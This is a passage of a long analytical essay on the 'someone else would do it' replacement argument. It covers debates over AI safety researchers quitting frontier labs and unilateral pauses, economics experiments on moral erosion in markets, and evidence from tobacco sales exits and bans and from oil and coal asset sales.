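In October 2026 Bengio asked researchers who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. He granted that they have "real reasons to continue", especially that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had just left Anthropic, on an atmosphere of "almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible. If each researcher is right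 that quitting alone would change nothing, they are in the position of Regan's two people, and many of them quitting together could achieve what one could not.

Bengio's disagreement with researchers who stay at AI companies is partly factual. He thinks that no company is prepared to build AI safely, and neither is the United States or China, so he sees little benefit in helping one of them win. A researcher who shared all of his values could still stay if she thought that her company's safety team halved the danger.

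Bengio also made the moral claim that "no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable". If it means that nobody may impose such a risk, the researcher should leave even if leaving increases the danger. If it means that everyone should make the danger as small as possible, the researcher has to compare the risks of leaving and staying. Bengio is open about his interest in the answer: he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops safer kinds of AI, and says it needs time and "people like you".

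### Alexander's case against stopping alone

At the end of October, Alexander named the opposing view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defined it by three demands. AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, whether or not the race continues without them. Their employees must quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. And countries that take the danger seriously must ban or heavily restrict AI progress, whatever other countries do. By his definition, its supporters have no plan for what happens if the race continues.

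Alexander prefers what he calls Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last for decades. If that fails, he wants Plan C, in which the safety-minded companies get as far ahead as they can and then pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would spend the pause on safety research, using nearly superintelligent AI, and release their system just before the others caught up. He calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better for a world that can't agree on a pause. He objects to SURA because he thinks it destroys Plan C while increasing the chance of Plan A only slightly, if at all.

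Decker (2026) agreed in *Three Points About AI Safety*, arguing that companies need a lead and some market power to afford costly precautions. If the leaders paused now, Decker argued, those behind would catch up, and companies would take more risks. This factual claim is plausible. But Decker also thinks AI has no realistic path to killing everyone for at least three years, which would give a company time to rebuild a lead lost in a short pause. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the essay, though Decker says its views are independent.

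### Irving's conditional pause

Irving replied that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In the conditional pause that Irving proposes, a company moves its researchers to safety research and to products instead of dismissing them, so it can keep earning money and retain its staff. It chooses its own definition of a pause, which is easier than negotiating one, and invites other companies and governments to improve it.

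Alexander's main objection does not apply to Irving's pause, because the company would resume training if nobody followed. The pause also resembles Regan's remedy, since the company tests whether anyone will cooperate and then acts on the result. Irving and Alexander would both let the company resume, so they disagree very little about what it may do. They mainly disagree about how much would be lost in a temporary pause and how likely it is to work.

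A calculation with invented numbers shows how these facts matter. Suppose that if a company pauses and nobody follows, it loses part of its lead and the risk of catastrophe rises by 1 percentage point, while if others join, the risk falls by 10 points. The pause is worthwhile if the chance that others join is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the company instead stops for good, and the risk rises by 10 points if nobody follows and still falls by 10 if others do, the chance has to be above 50%. Someone who thinks rivals are 20% likely to follow in either case should support the temporary pause and oppose stopping for good.

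In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, proposed a similar sequence that includes China. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate hard for an international slowdown. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. If so, the few months that Plan C might gain would also be far too short.

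### Mowshowitz on the supposed trade-off

Mowshowitz accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of the hope for a good outcome then depends on the fallback, Plan C. He denies that asking companies to stop usually ruins Plan C. He thinks many of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. Extreme demands could damage Plan C, but he expects reasonable ones to help it slightly, though he is unsure. He also thinks that people who quit and explain why do raise awareness. These are all factual disagreements, and better evidence about how companies respond to pressure could narrow them.

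Mowshowitz and Alexander also disagree about what is permissible. Mowshowitz says he is not a deontologist (someone who holds that certain acts are wrong even when they have the best results), but he thinks that building something that might kill everyone is evil by a deontologist's standards. On that view, the existence of a worse builder doesn't excuse building it, just as the existence of a second murderer wouldn't excuse the first.

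A defender of the companies could fairly answer that putting a life at risk is not always wrong, since a surgeon may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die. But the surgeon needs the patient's consent first, and AI companies have not obtained consent from the people whose lives they put at risk. Consent would matter even if a company had estimated the risks correctly, and a government with a democratic mandate would be better placed to give it than a company's board.

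### Buterin, Pace and the choice of analogy

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued against Alexander by citing an essay Alexander himself wrote in the 2010s. In it, Alexander favored methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest debate, over methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Buterin thinks Plan C betrays that ideal, because speeding up to get ahead works just as well for a reckless company as for a careful one. He thinks it also fails Kant's test, because a world in which every group that trusts its own motives speeds up is more dangerous for everyone.

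This disagreement is mostly about what people may do when they believe they are right and know that their opponents also think themselves right. It is also partly factual, because a company that trusts its own motives may be right to trust them.

In a reply to Buterin that Pace quotes, Alexander rejects the idea that people should press the better side to surrender if bargaining fails, and he offers four comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks both American parties lie constantly. He would not ask Ukrainians to desert their army on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He stays on Twitter, which he hates, because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

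In December Pace answered with different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a new social media platform is so addictive that it kills its users, and a competitor builds an equally deadly one, planning to make it safe once everyone has joined.

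Alexander and Pace each assume part of the answer in their comparisons. In Alexander's comparisons, the better side doesn't threaten to destroy everyone by continuing. Nuclear weapons come closest, but a country can keep them as a deterrent without firing them, whereas the AI companies intend to build and release systems they consider dangerous. In the Mexican case, Pace assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, but Alexander proposes Plan C for a world in which no government has stopped the race.

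They also differ about how dangerous the careful company is. If its AI had a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's had a one in five chance, Alexander's comparisons would fit well. If the careful company's chance were instead one in ten, it would still be the safer of the two, but it would be doing something close to what Pace describes. Measuring the risks could show which case is real, but not whether a company may expose the whole world to a one in ten chance of disaster because someone else would expose it to a greater one.

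## Laboratory experiments on the excuse that someone else will do it

The replacement argument, morally sound or not, can give people a convenient reason to do what they already wanted to do. Economists have tested this by offering people money to cause harm and varying whether someone else could cause it if they refused.

These experiments can show whether people behave worse when they believe someone else would do the harm anyway. They can't show whether a replacement exists in tobacco or AI, because the researchers decide whether there is one in the experiment. The replacement also does exactly the same harm, so the experiments test the weak version of the argument, not the strong one.

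If the harm will happen either way, someone who cares only about results has no reason to turn down the money, so people who take it in these conditions aren't necessarily making excuses. Some of the experiments are therefore designed to distinguish people's response to the harm being inevitable from a search for a justification.

### Mice, markets and repeated choices

Armin Falk and Nora Szech began this line of research with "Morals and Markets" (2013). In Bonn, 124 participants watched a video of mice dying from poison gas, then each chose between taking €10 and saving a mouse left over from animal research, which would otherwise die. 46.0% took the money. Other participants, paired as buyer and seller, bargained over how to split €20, and a mouse died if they agreed. Over ten rounds, 72.2% of the 36 sellers were willing at least once to accept €10 or less. Falk and Szech concluded that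 markets erode moral values.

Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, pointed out that the people deciding alone had chosen once and the traders ten times. They re-ran the comparison with 604 students in Zurich, replacing the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs for a leprosy patient's surgery. Among those who chose once, 41.2% of people deciding alone and 41.8% of traders would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. Among those who chose ten times, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, not a significant difference. People's standards had fallen because of repetition rather than the market.

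Part of the effect of repetition arises because both teams used the lowest price a person accepted in any round. By each person's median price, about 57% of both groups would give up the donation over ten rounds, still more than among people who chose once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have made people feel permitted to choose selfishly in another. If companies behave similarly, a developer that decides afresh with each model will find restraint harder to keep up than one that decides once.

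Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024), in *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, also gave both groups the same number of rounds, but they found an effect of markets. Over four rounds, 89% of traders cancelled a €1.50 donation for measles vaccines at least once for €1.50 or less, compared with 59% of people deciding alone. Differences between the comparison groups may explain the disagreement. In Zurich, people deciding alone also decided how much money another participant received, which gave them an extra reason to give up the donation. Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) argued in a discussion paper of the same title that a choice between one's own gain and a harm to outsiders is the better benchmark.

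Bargaining in pairs is a poor test of the excuse that someone else will do it, because either person can prevent the harm by refusing to agree.

### When refusing changes nothing

In "Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes" (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber put participants into groups of eight who decided at the same time. If anyone in the group chose the money, eight mice died. Significantly more people chose the money than when each decided alone about one mouse, and the researchers found the same pattern with charitable donations. The excuse that someone else would do it was almost always true, because if the other seven refused as often as the people who decided alone in 2013, all seven would refuse only about 1.3% of the time, leaving the decision to the eighth.

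Ziegler and colleagues created a similar situation in a market with five buyers and five sellers, in which each trade cancelled one vaccine donation. The first trades were worth a few euros to the buyer and seller together, and the last only €0.20. The researchers varied how much each person could trade, with 100 participants in each version:

| Most that one person could trade | Share of possible trades completed | Participants who tried to make the least profitable trades |
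|---|---|---|
| 1 unit of 5 | 75.5% | 16% |
| 3 units of 15 | 78.3% | 32% |
| All 15 units | 99% | 83% |

In the first two versions, a trader who held back could reduce the total number of trades. In the third, anyone could take the trades that others left, and the result was almost the same as if nobody had cared about the vaccines. The last three trades together earned the traders €0.60 and cost the charity €4.50.

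The evidence suggests that the replacement excuse produced this result, rather than a few callous traders making all the trades. The researchers had earlier measured how much money each person wanted for cancelling a donation. Even among the half who wanted the most, 72% tried to make the least profitable trades. When Ziegler and colleagues filled markets with people of moderate scruples, 99.8% of the trades still went through.

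The experimenters also changed what traders believed about how others would act. Just before a late trade, some participants saw figures from an earlier session in which an average of 8.5 traders had been active at that point, while others saw figures from a session in which none had. Among those who then had to make the first offers, 70% of participants shown the higher figure tried to trade, compared with 44% of those shown zero. This is good evidence that expecting others to act makes people more willing to act.

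Spectators who saw the same screens but could not trade predicted about as much activity as the traders did, so the traders do not seem to have invented convenient beliefs. The traders' reasoning is still partly unclear, because their answers to a second question, about how likely their own choice was to be decisive, were unrelated to their answers to the first.

The excuse was true in the third market partly because people believed it. Many traders had scruples but traded because they expected the others to, much like Regan's two people who each fail to push a button because the other won't. Ziegler and colleagues also found that after trading in markets with higher trading limits, people were too pessimistic about one another's morals, apparently because they didn't allow for how much the market had encouraged the others to trade. An AI company could make the same mistake if it concludes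 from a rival's speed that the rival would never agree to slow down.

### Shoppers who hear the excuse

*Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) tested whether the excuse works when people merely read it. In an online survey, a representative sample of Germans chose between an ordinary and an organic cotton shirt, apples from New Zealand and from Germany, and a flight and a train from Munich to Paris. The first option in each pair was cheaper and caused more carbon emissions. The researchers carried out one of the choices for one participant in five, either paying the participant the price difference or paying for an equivalent cut in emissions.

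One group read a replacement excuse, such as "if you don't take the flight, someone else might take it instead". Another read a waste excuse, such as that the seat might stay empty. A third read only the underlying facts, for example that tickets were still available and other people faced the same decision. A control group read none of this.

Holzmann (2026), in *Consumption Choices and Policy Preferences under Social Interdependence*, gives the full results for 2,408 people. The replacement excuse raised the share choosing the ordinary shirt by 7.2 percentage points, from 36.3%, and the share choosing the flight by 6.7 points, from 29.5%. It had no clear effect on the choice of apples. None of these effects was significantly larger than that of the facts alone, so the excuse may have worked mainly by informing people about the situation. The waste excuse had a larger effect, raising the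 high-carbon choices by 8 to 12 points, significantly more than the facts did.

In a second experiment, with 1,863 people, Holzmann tested what happens when another person can actually replace the buyer. Two products were for sale, and each purchase earned the buyer €2 and cancelled an offset for 25 kg of carbon dioxide. People buying alone bought 0.92 products on average. When a second person could buy whatever the first left, the two together bought 1.58. First buyers bought about as many as people buying alone, so second buyers must have bought roughly 60% of what was left, a replacement rate of about 0.6.

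The first buyers therefore did not act on the excuse, although it was largely true. Their reason may have had little to do with the climate. Holzmann suggests they thought it unfair to buy both products and leave the other person with nothing.

Participants also voted on a carbon price that would apply to everyone in their group. Holzmann expected more support from people whom others could replace, because a common rule would deal with that problem. When the revenue went to the state budget, their support was about 5 percentage points lower than the 40% among people buying alone. When the revenue went to the participants or to climate projects, there was no significant difference. People who would lose by holding back alone do not automatically want a rule that binds everyone, although here too, some may have worried about pricing others out.

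### Why the results on norms disagree

The most direct test of the excuse is in a working paper, *The limits to moral erosion in markets*. Bartling and Özdemir (2017) reported that people did not use the excuse where a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if another participant could do so instead. In the published version, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) claim only that the data are "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm limits the excuse.

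Ziegler and colleagues seem to contradict this. On average, their participants rated cancelling a donation as at best "somewhat socially inappropriate", and the rating was about the same in all three markets. In the market where anyone could replace anyone, participants cancelled nearly every donation even though they still recognized the norm against it.

The strength of the norm may explain some of the difference, since people can more easily excuse an act they consider somewhat inappropriate than one they clearly condemn. But even strong disapproval does not stop everyone. In the Zurich experiment, 61 of 62 raters expected most people to call it inappropriate to take 20 francs instead of funding the surgery, yet about four in ten participants gave up funding the surgery for 10 francs or less.

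The setting probably matters as well. The traders could watch others trade, round after round, and each further trade did only a little more harm. Holzmann reports that Falk, Neuber and Szech found no increase in selfish choices when people decided one after another, which fits the behaviour of Holzmann's own first buyers. In *If I don't buy it, someone else will*, Abellan plans an experiment with one, two or four possible buyers and interprets earlier results outside markets as depending strongly on both norms and people's beliefs about whether their own choice is decisive. On that reading, people can abandon a mild norm when someone else seems nearly certain to act in their place, but may still follow a strong one. An experiment could test this by varying both the strength of the norm and how certain replacement looks.

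If Bartling and Özdemir are right, stigma can make people less likely to act on the excuse even when someone else really would do the work. An engineer who hears that someone else will take the job may still turn it down if everyone she respects would condemn the work. But her refusal alone would not reduce the harm. In Ziegler and colleagues' third market, a trade needed only one willing buyer and one willing seller, so disapproval could prevent it only by deterring all five people on one side. If stigma deters only the most scrupulous people, others may do just as much of the work in their place.

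The excuse can also weaken the stigma of high-carbon choices. In Holzmann's survey, people who read the replacement excuse rated the ordinary shirt and the New Zealand apples as more socially acceptable than the control group did, although the plain facts had a similar, smaller effect. Companies that repeat the argument in public may therefore reduce the disapproval that restrains their staff and customers. Correcting people's beliefs may not reverse this, because participants had overestimated by 11 to 23 points how many others chose the high-carbon options, but learning the true figures a week or two later made little difference to their choices.

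### From participants to companies

These experiments involved students or members of online panels, who stood to gain at most a few tens of euros. A company's board may have billions at stake, along with legal duties to shareholders and a reputation to protect. Larger profits could make the excuse more tempting, but the excuse could be harder to accept when the harm is people's deaths rather than a cancelled donation. Experiments with such small stakes can't show which effect would be stronger.

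Boards also decide as groups, but Falk and colleagues' groups of eight resemble them only loosely, because any one member could cause the harm, whereas directors usually need a majority. Ziegler and colleagues cite a voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020), which found mixed evidence that people behave worse when their own vote matters less.

The biggest difference between the experiments and a company's decision is how much people know about the replacement. Participants knew from the rules that someone could step in, and in the markets they could watch it happen. A company has to guess what its rivals would do, and its executives often gain from guessing that the rivals would carry on. When Ziegler and colleagues changed traders' expectations, traders became about 5 percentage points more likely to trade for each additional person they expected to be active. If employees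 respond the same way, an executive who overstates how many rivals would carry on, even sincerely, can make them more willing to continue.

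## What followed when cigarette sellers left or were banned

No large manufacturer seems to have closed its business to stop people smoking, so nobody has tested Philip Morris International's prediction about its own exit. Researchers can instead look at what happened when an American pharmacy chain stopped selling tobacco, two governments banned all legal sales, and four Asian countries let in new sellers.

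### A pharmacy chain stops selling

CVS, which had more than 7,800 pharmacies in the United States, stopped selling tobacco on 3 September 2014. Its customers could buy the same brands at the nearest petrol station, so the case tests only the weak version of the argument.

Polinski, Howell and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of CVS Pharmacy’s Discontinuance of Tobacco Sales on Cigarette Purchasing (2012–2014)*, followed 8,952 households that had bought cigarettes in the summer before CVS stopped selling them. The researchers worked for CVS, which paid for the study. They counted a household as having stopped buying if it bought no cigarettes for six months. Of the 185 households that had bought only at CVS, 31% stopped buying within a year, compared with 19% of those that had bought only elsewhere. After adjusting for income, the number of packs bought and other differences, CVS-only households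 were 38% more likely to stop. Households that had bought from both CVS and other shops were no more likely to stop than those that had bought only elsewhere.

The CVS-only households were light buyers, with a median of four packs in three months against ten for households that shopped elsewhere. Light buyers often go months without buying cigarettes anyway, so the researchers repeated the comparison for the previous year. In that year 17% of CVS-only households stopped buying, compared with 27% after CVS's decision, while the share for other households was 12% both times. The difference is probably real, but it depends on just 20 households in one year and 25 in the next.

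Polinski and colleagues also compared 13 states where CVS had at least 15% of the retail market with the three that had no CVS stores. They calculated that over eight months, smokers in the CVS states bought about five fewer packs each, or 95 million in total, a 1% drop in sales. These figures are inconsistent, because five packs would be 1% of purchases only if the average smoker bought over 500 packs in eight months, more than two a day.

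The figure of five packs is also doubtful. It comes from a gap that widened by 0.14 packs per smoker each month. But in the same model, purchases in the CVS states rose by an estimated half a pack or so per month when CVS stopped selling cigarettes. The researchers left this increase out because it was not statistically significant. Including it reduces the total fall from five packs to about one. Three states are also a small comparison group, and legal cannabis shops opened in two of them, Colorado and Washington, that year.

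CVS estimated that it had held 1.5% to 2% of the American tobacco market, according to Fox News' *CVS says its ban on cigarette sales has reduced smoking* (2015). If sales really fell by 1%, other shops replaced between a third and a half of the sales CVS gave up. The true rate was probably higher, because CVS must have had more than its national share in the states where it was strongest. With a 3% share there, for example, the rate would be two-thirds.

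Other research found smaller effects. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Should Drug Stores Be in the Tobacco Business?*, Ali Goli and Pradeep Chintagunta found little evidence that smokers' overall behaviour changes when pharmacies stop selling tobacco. *The Impact of the CVS Removal of Tobacco Products on Cigarette Consumption* compared smokers in the counties with the most CVS stores to those in counties with none. The chance of trying to quit rose by 1.1 percentage points, but how often people smoked did not change significantly. Other shops probably replaced most, but not quite all, of CVS's sales.

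Smokers switch between products easily too. After an earthquake damaged its factories in March 2011, Japan Tobacco permanently dropped 23 minor products. Nakamura and Yao (2020), in *Impact of Choice Set on Tobacco Consumption*, used barcode records to study 664 smokers who had bought the dropped products. They concluded that these smokers switched to cigarettes with less tar and nicotine but did not smoke fewer cigarettes, although one estimate shows a fall of about 19 cigarettes a month.

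### South Africa bans all sales

South Africa banned the sale of all tobacco and vaping products from 27 March to 17 August 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. Independent researchers had estimated that illegal sellers already held over 30% of the cigarette market in 2017.

van Walbeek, Hill and Filby (2023), in *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa*, used a broadly representative telephone survey from the end of that year. It included 737 people who had smoked before the ban. Of these, 7.8% said they had quit during the ban, but more than half of the quitters had since started again, leaving 3.5% who had stayed off cigarettes throughout. Almost as many, 3.7%, had smoked through the ban and quit after it ended, so the ban can't take credit for much lasting change.

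van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek (2022), in *When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal*, asked smokers how they got their cigarettes. In three large online surveys, about 93% of those who kept smoking had bought cigarettes during the ban. The average price rose from 1.67 rand per cigarette in March to 5.69 in June. Continuing smokers cut their daily consumption by 18%. The researchers recruited partly through a petition against the ban, and their sample had too many heavy smokers and too few poor people. But about 9% of it quit, close to the figure in the representative survey.

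These numbers allow a rough estimate of the replacement rate. If 91% of smokers kept smoking and each smoked 18% less, total consumption fell by about a quarter. If illegal sellers supplied 30 of every 100 cigarettes before the ban, then the ban removed the other 70 and illegal sellers replaced about 45 of them, a replacement rate of 0.64. This estimate assumes that the people who quit had smoked as much as everyone else, and it ignores cigarettes that smokers had stockpiled.

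The illegal sellers who filled the gap seem to have got much of their supply from legal factories. From May, the government let manufacturers produce cigarettes for export. *A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* cites a report that at least two-thirds of these cigarettes stayed in the country and were sold illegally.

Local manufacturers benefited most, as their share of the cigarettes bought by the online sample rose from 22% to almost 75%. These companies had long sold many of their cigarettes too cheaply to have paid the full tax. When the ban ended, prices nearly returned to their old level, but the local companies kept about a third of the market. Van der Zee and colleagues concluded that a large tax increase would have done as much for public health, raised money, and probably not strengthened the illegal market.

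Smokers knew that the ban was temporary, which gave them less reason to quit than a permanent ban would have. The stress of the pandemic may also have kept some people smoking. Neither research team had a comparison group of smokers under a similar lockdown with cigarettes still on sale.

### Bhutan's long ban

Bhutan banned tobacco sales in 2004, and a 2010 law extended the ban to growing, making and distributing it. According to *Current tobacco use and its associated factors among adults*, people could still import a limited amount for their own use if they paid tax on it. In 2011 a court sentenced a monk to three years in prison for bringing in a few dollars' worth of chewing tobacco.

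Despite Bhutan's ban, 22.2% of its school students used tobacco in 2019, according to *Trends in prevalence and correlates of tobacco use among school-going adolescents*. Bhutan has a long border with India, where tobacco is legal and cheap. The ban didn't eliminate supply, but nobody knows how many students would have used tobacco without it.

The pandemic led Bhutan to allow tobacco sales, the opposite of South Africa's response. The government closed the Indian border in 2020 and feared that tobacco smugglers would bring the virus across, so it let a state-owned company sell tobacco. Parliament legalized sales the following year.

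### Four Asian markets open to American companies

If one cigarette seller were a perfect substitute for another, a new seller would take customers from the existing ones without adding any smokers. The United States created a test of this in the 1980s, when it threatened Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and Thailand with trade sanctions unless they opened their cigarette markets, which state or former state monopolies had dominated.

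Chaloupka and Laixuthai (1996), in *U.S. Trade Policy and Cigarette Smoking in Asia*, used annual data from ten Asian countries to estimate the effect of opening markets to American cigarettes. American companies took much business from the monopolies, but total smoking also grew. By 1991, consumption per person in the four countries that had opened their markets was nearly 10% higher than it would have been if those markets had stayed closed.

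Advertising is a likely reason. According to a 2000 report by the US Surgeon General, the Japanese monopoly advertised little until the Americans arrived, and then greatly increased its advertising. Cigarettes rose from 40th to second place in Japanese television advertising. In South Korea, the share of teenage boys who smoked reportedly rose from 18% to 30% in a single year, and the share of girls from 2% to 9%. Changes that fast may partly reflect differences between surveys.

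The companies said their advertising only encouraged smokers to switch brands, according to *International Trade*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor. If that were true, total consumption should not have risen. The 10% estimate is uncertain, though, because it relies on a few countries whose incomes and habits were changing quickly.

Later government policy also mattered. In Taiwan, cigarette consumption per person fell between 1987 and 1996 as the government introduced anti-smoking policies, largely in response to the American companies. Thailand had to admit foreign cigarettes, but an international trade panel let it keep its ban on cigarette advertising because the ban applied equally to Thai and foreign brands. By 1993 imports had only about 4% of the Thai market.

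These results support the campaigners who argued that BAT should leave Myanmar because a less efficient owner would do less harm. The state monopolies were poor at selling cigarettes, and skilled competitors made the whole market grow. But the growth might not reverse if those competitors left, because the new smokers would still be addicted and the monopolies had learned to advertise.

### Australia's illegal market

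In Australia, legal sellers stayed open but lost most of their customers to illegal ones. The federal tax is about A$1.50 per cigarette, or about A$30 on a pack of 20, according to The Straits Times' *Australian state cracks down on illegal tobacco shops as nicotine use surges* (2026). The government's revenue from legal tobacco fell from A$16.3 billion in 2019–20 to A$7.7 billion in 2024–25, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Australia Trying to Define Extent of Illicit Tobacco Crisis*. The tax on each cigarette rose over those years, so legal sales must have fallen by more than half.

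*The Illicit Tobacco Crisis in Australia*, a report by the opposition parties' Coalition Taskforce to Tackle Illegal Tobacco, cites widely differing official estimates of the illegal share of tobacco. The tax office estimated that 25% of tobacco consumed in 2023–24 was illegal. The commissioner for illicit tobacco put the share at 50% to 60% for 2024–25, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics put it at 69% on a comparable basis.

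The methods explain much of the difference. The commissioner's office used chemical traces in sewage to estimate how much tobacco people had consumed. The tax office (ATO) now accepts that its method misses part of the market, and its documents say that sewage samples indicate a significantly larger market. The bureau describes its figures as experimental in *Household consumption of illicit tobacco and nicotine products* (ABS, 2026).

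The bureau also estimated that the illegal share of all nicotine, including vapes, rose from 12% in 2017 to 80% in 2025, while total nicotine consumption grew by 40%, according to AAP's *New data lights up enormity of tobacco black market*. For every 100 units of nicotine that Australians consumed in 2017, legal sales had fallen by 60 units by 2025 (from 88 to 28), while illegal sales had risen by 100 (from 12 to 112). Some of the illegal growth came from new users attracted by vapes, which Australians can legally buy only from pharmacies, so these figures don't show a replacement rate above 1.

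Tobacco Reporter's *Illegal Tobacco Costs Australia Billions, Fuels Crime* reported in November 2025 that Australia's criminal intelligence agency had linked the illegal trade to at least three deaths and 200 firebombings. BAT's warning that criminals would take over has largely come true there. But smoking kills around 20,000 Australians a year, so the violence adds very little to the deaths per cigarette. The low prices of illegal cigarettes probably do more harm, because they make it easier to keep smoking.

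### Is the tax to blame?

Crosby (2026), in *The tax that built a black market*, blames the federal tobacco tax for the gangs, arson and higher insurance costs on Australian main streets. In September 2026 the opposition proposed cutting the tax sharply. Three public health researchers replied in Economics for Health's *Cutting the Tobacco Excise Won't Stop the Illegal Trade* (2026) that other countries had solved the problem differently. The arithmetic supports them, at least for moderate cuts, because a smuggler would still avoid A$15 in tax on every pack if the government halved the rate.

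However, large tax cuts can reduce smuggling. In the early 1990s, Canadian manufacturers exported huge numbers of cigarettes to the United States, and smugglers brought most of them back to avoid Canadian tax. The Surgeon General's report says that these exports fell substantially after Canada cut its taxes in 1994. In 2008, two of the manufacturers pleaded guilty to charges connected with the smuggling.

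Britain kept raising its tobacco tax after 2000 but also gave customs more staff and scanners, and the illegal share of cigarettes fell from about a fifth to about a tenth within a decade. A high tax seems to create an opportunity for smuggling, and enforcement affects how many people take it.

Australia's border force seized 2.53 billion cigarettes in 2024–25 but said that it "can't seize this problem away". State governments were slow to act against the shops that sold illegal cigarettes. In June 2026 Victoria introduced a bill to let police and its tobacco regulator close such shops. Taxes, vaping restrictions and organized crime all increased over the same years, so the national figures can't show how much each contributed.

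### How reliable are the industry's estimates?

Tobacco companies pay for many estimates of illegal trade and have an interest in high ones. Watts (2026) argues in *Big Tobacco using organised crime boom to undermine public health* that the companies are using Australia's illegal market to lobby against health policies. Their consultants often collect discarded packs and count those not meant for sale in the country. This can overstate smuggling, because travellers legally bring some foreign packs home. In 2019, researchers at the University of Bath reviewed assessments of the industry's data and found widespread complaints that it exaggerated illegal trade.

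In Australia, though, the industry's recent figures look too low. For 2017, KPMG, an accounting firm working for the companies, estimated that about 15% of tobacco was illegal, close to the bureau's 12% for all nicotine. For 2024, another firm working for the industry estimated just under 40%, well below the figures from the commissioner and the bureau. In South Africa, surveys by the multinationals and by independent researchers both found local brands selling at prices too low for the full tax to have been paid.

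Anyone using an industry estimate of the illegal cigarette market should check it against tax receipts or sewage data before accepting or dismissing it. Even an accurate estimate of the market's size is not evidence for the industry's claim that high taxes created the market.

### One company's exit and a ban on everyone

The cases bear on different premises of the replacement argument:

| Case | Premises it supports | Premises it weakens |
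|---|---|---|
| CVS | Others can step in, on nearly the same scale | The replacement does more harm |
| South Africa | Others can step in; the replacement is somewhat worse, because it avoids tax | The replacement is on nearly the same scale; the industry plays no part in creating it |
| Bhutan | Others can step in, even after many years | None clearly |
| Four Asian markets | None clearly | A seller's presence does not add to demand; no rule could bind both sellers |
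| Australia | Others can step in on a large scale; the replacement is somewhat worse | None clearly |

All the evidence that replacement sellers are worse comes from places where illegal sellers replaced legal ones, so it applies to bans and steep taxes but not to one company's exit. When CVS stopped selling cigarettes, other legal shops served its customers under the same taxes and age limits.

A large manufacturer's exit could reduce smoking by more than CVS's did. CVS took away only a place to buy cigarettes, and every brand remained on sale nearby with its advertising unchanged. A manufacturer that closed its factories and retired its brands would also end its marketing, and the Asian results suggest that marketing creates some of the demand. Rivals would still win over most of its customers, but they might recruit fewer new smokers with one fewer competitor to outspend.

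## What happened to oil fields and coal mines after they were sold

When a company sells an oil field, the buyer gets the wells, the pipelines and often the staff. The field stays in use, so the replacement rate is close to 1, and any change in the harm it does should come mostly from the change of owner. A sale is therefore the cleanest test of the strong version of the replacement argument.

Comparing a field before and after a sale can still mislead. Pipes leak more as they age, whoever owns them, companies tend to sell their worst assets, and a buyer may pump more oil as well as take less care. The better studies therefore compare sold assets with similar ones that were not sold.

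### American factories and wells

Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, studied 888 deals between 2000 and 2020 in which companies sold a total of 1,105 American plants that release toxic chemicals. They compared the change in each plant's releases after its sale with the change at unsold plants, including plants in the same industry and state. They found no significant difference, and the new owners did about as much as the old ones to prevent and treat waste.

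One study concluded that selling a polluting plant makes the seller look cleaner without reducing pollution overall. Bad publicity about the environment nearly doubled the chance that a company would sell such a plant. After a sale, the seller's environmental and social ratings improved, and regulators took action against it less often.

The same result also counts against the strong version of the argument. Duchin and colleagues found that buyers were about 8 percentage points more likely than sellers to be private companies, and 5 points less likely to have a rating for environmental and social conduct. If scrutiny had kept the sellers careful, pollution should have risen when less scrutinized companies took over, but the researchers did not detect a rise.

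The study may have missed a modest change in releases, because a few plants release far more than the rest. Plants release an average of 16,893 pounds of a given chemical per year, but the median is 483, so a change too small for the study to detect could still matter at a typical plant. All the plants also remained under American pollution law, which limits how careless a buyer can be.

The evidence that buyers do more harm is stronger for the end of an oil well's life. Owners are supposed to plug wells that have stopped producing, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, because open wells can leak methane and contaminate groundwater. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) used records of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023 and found that wells that change hands produce about as much oil and gas as other wells but are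 less likely to end up plugged. According to NBER's summary of the research, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), idle wells were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years after a transfer than wells that had not changed hands. The gap was about 9 points when a large company sold to a small one.

An old well can be worth more to a small company than to a large one, partly because the small company can go bankrupt and leave the public to pay for clean-up. Some of the difference may arise because small companies also keep weak wells producing for longer. But for clean-up, the harm ratio seems to be above 1. This is a good reason for large companies not to sell old wells to small ones, but a poor reason to keep pumping, because a large company can plug a well without another company taking it over.

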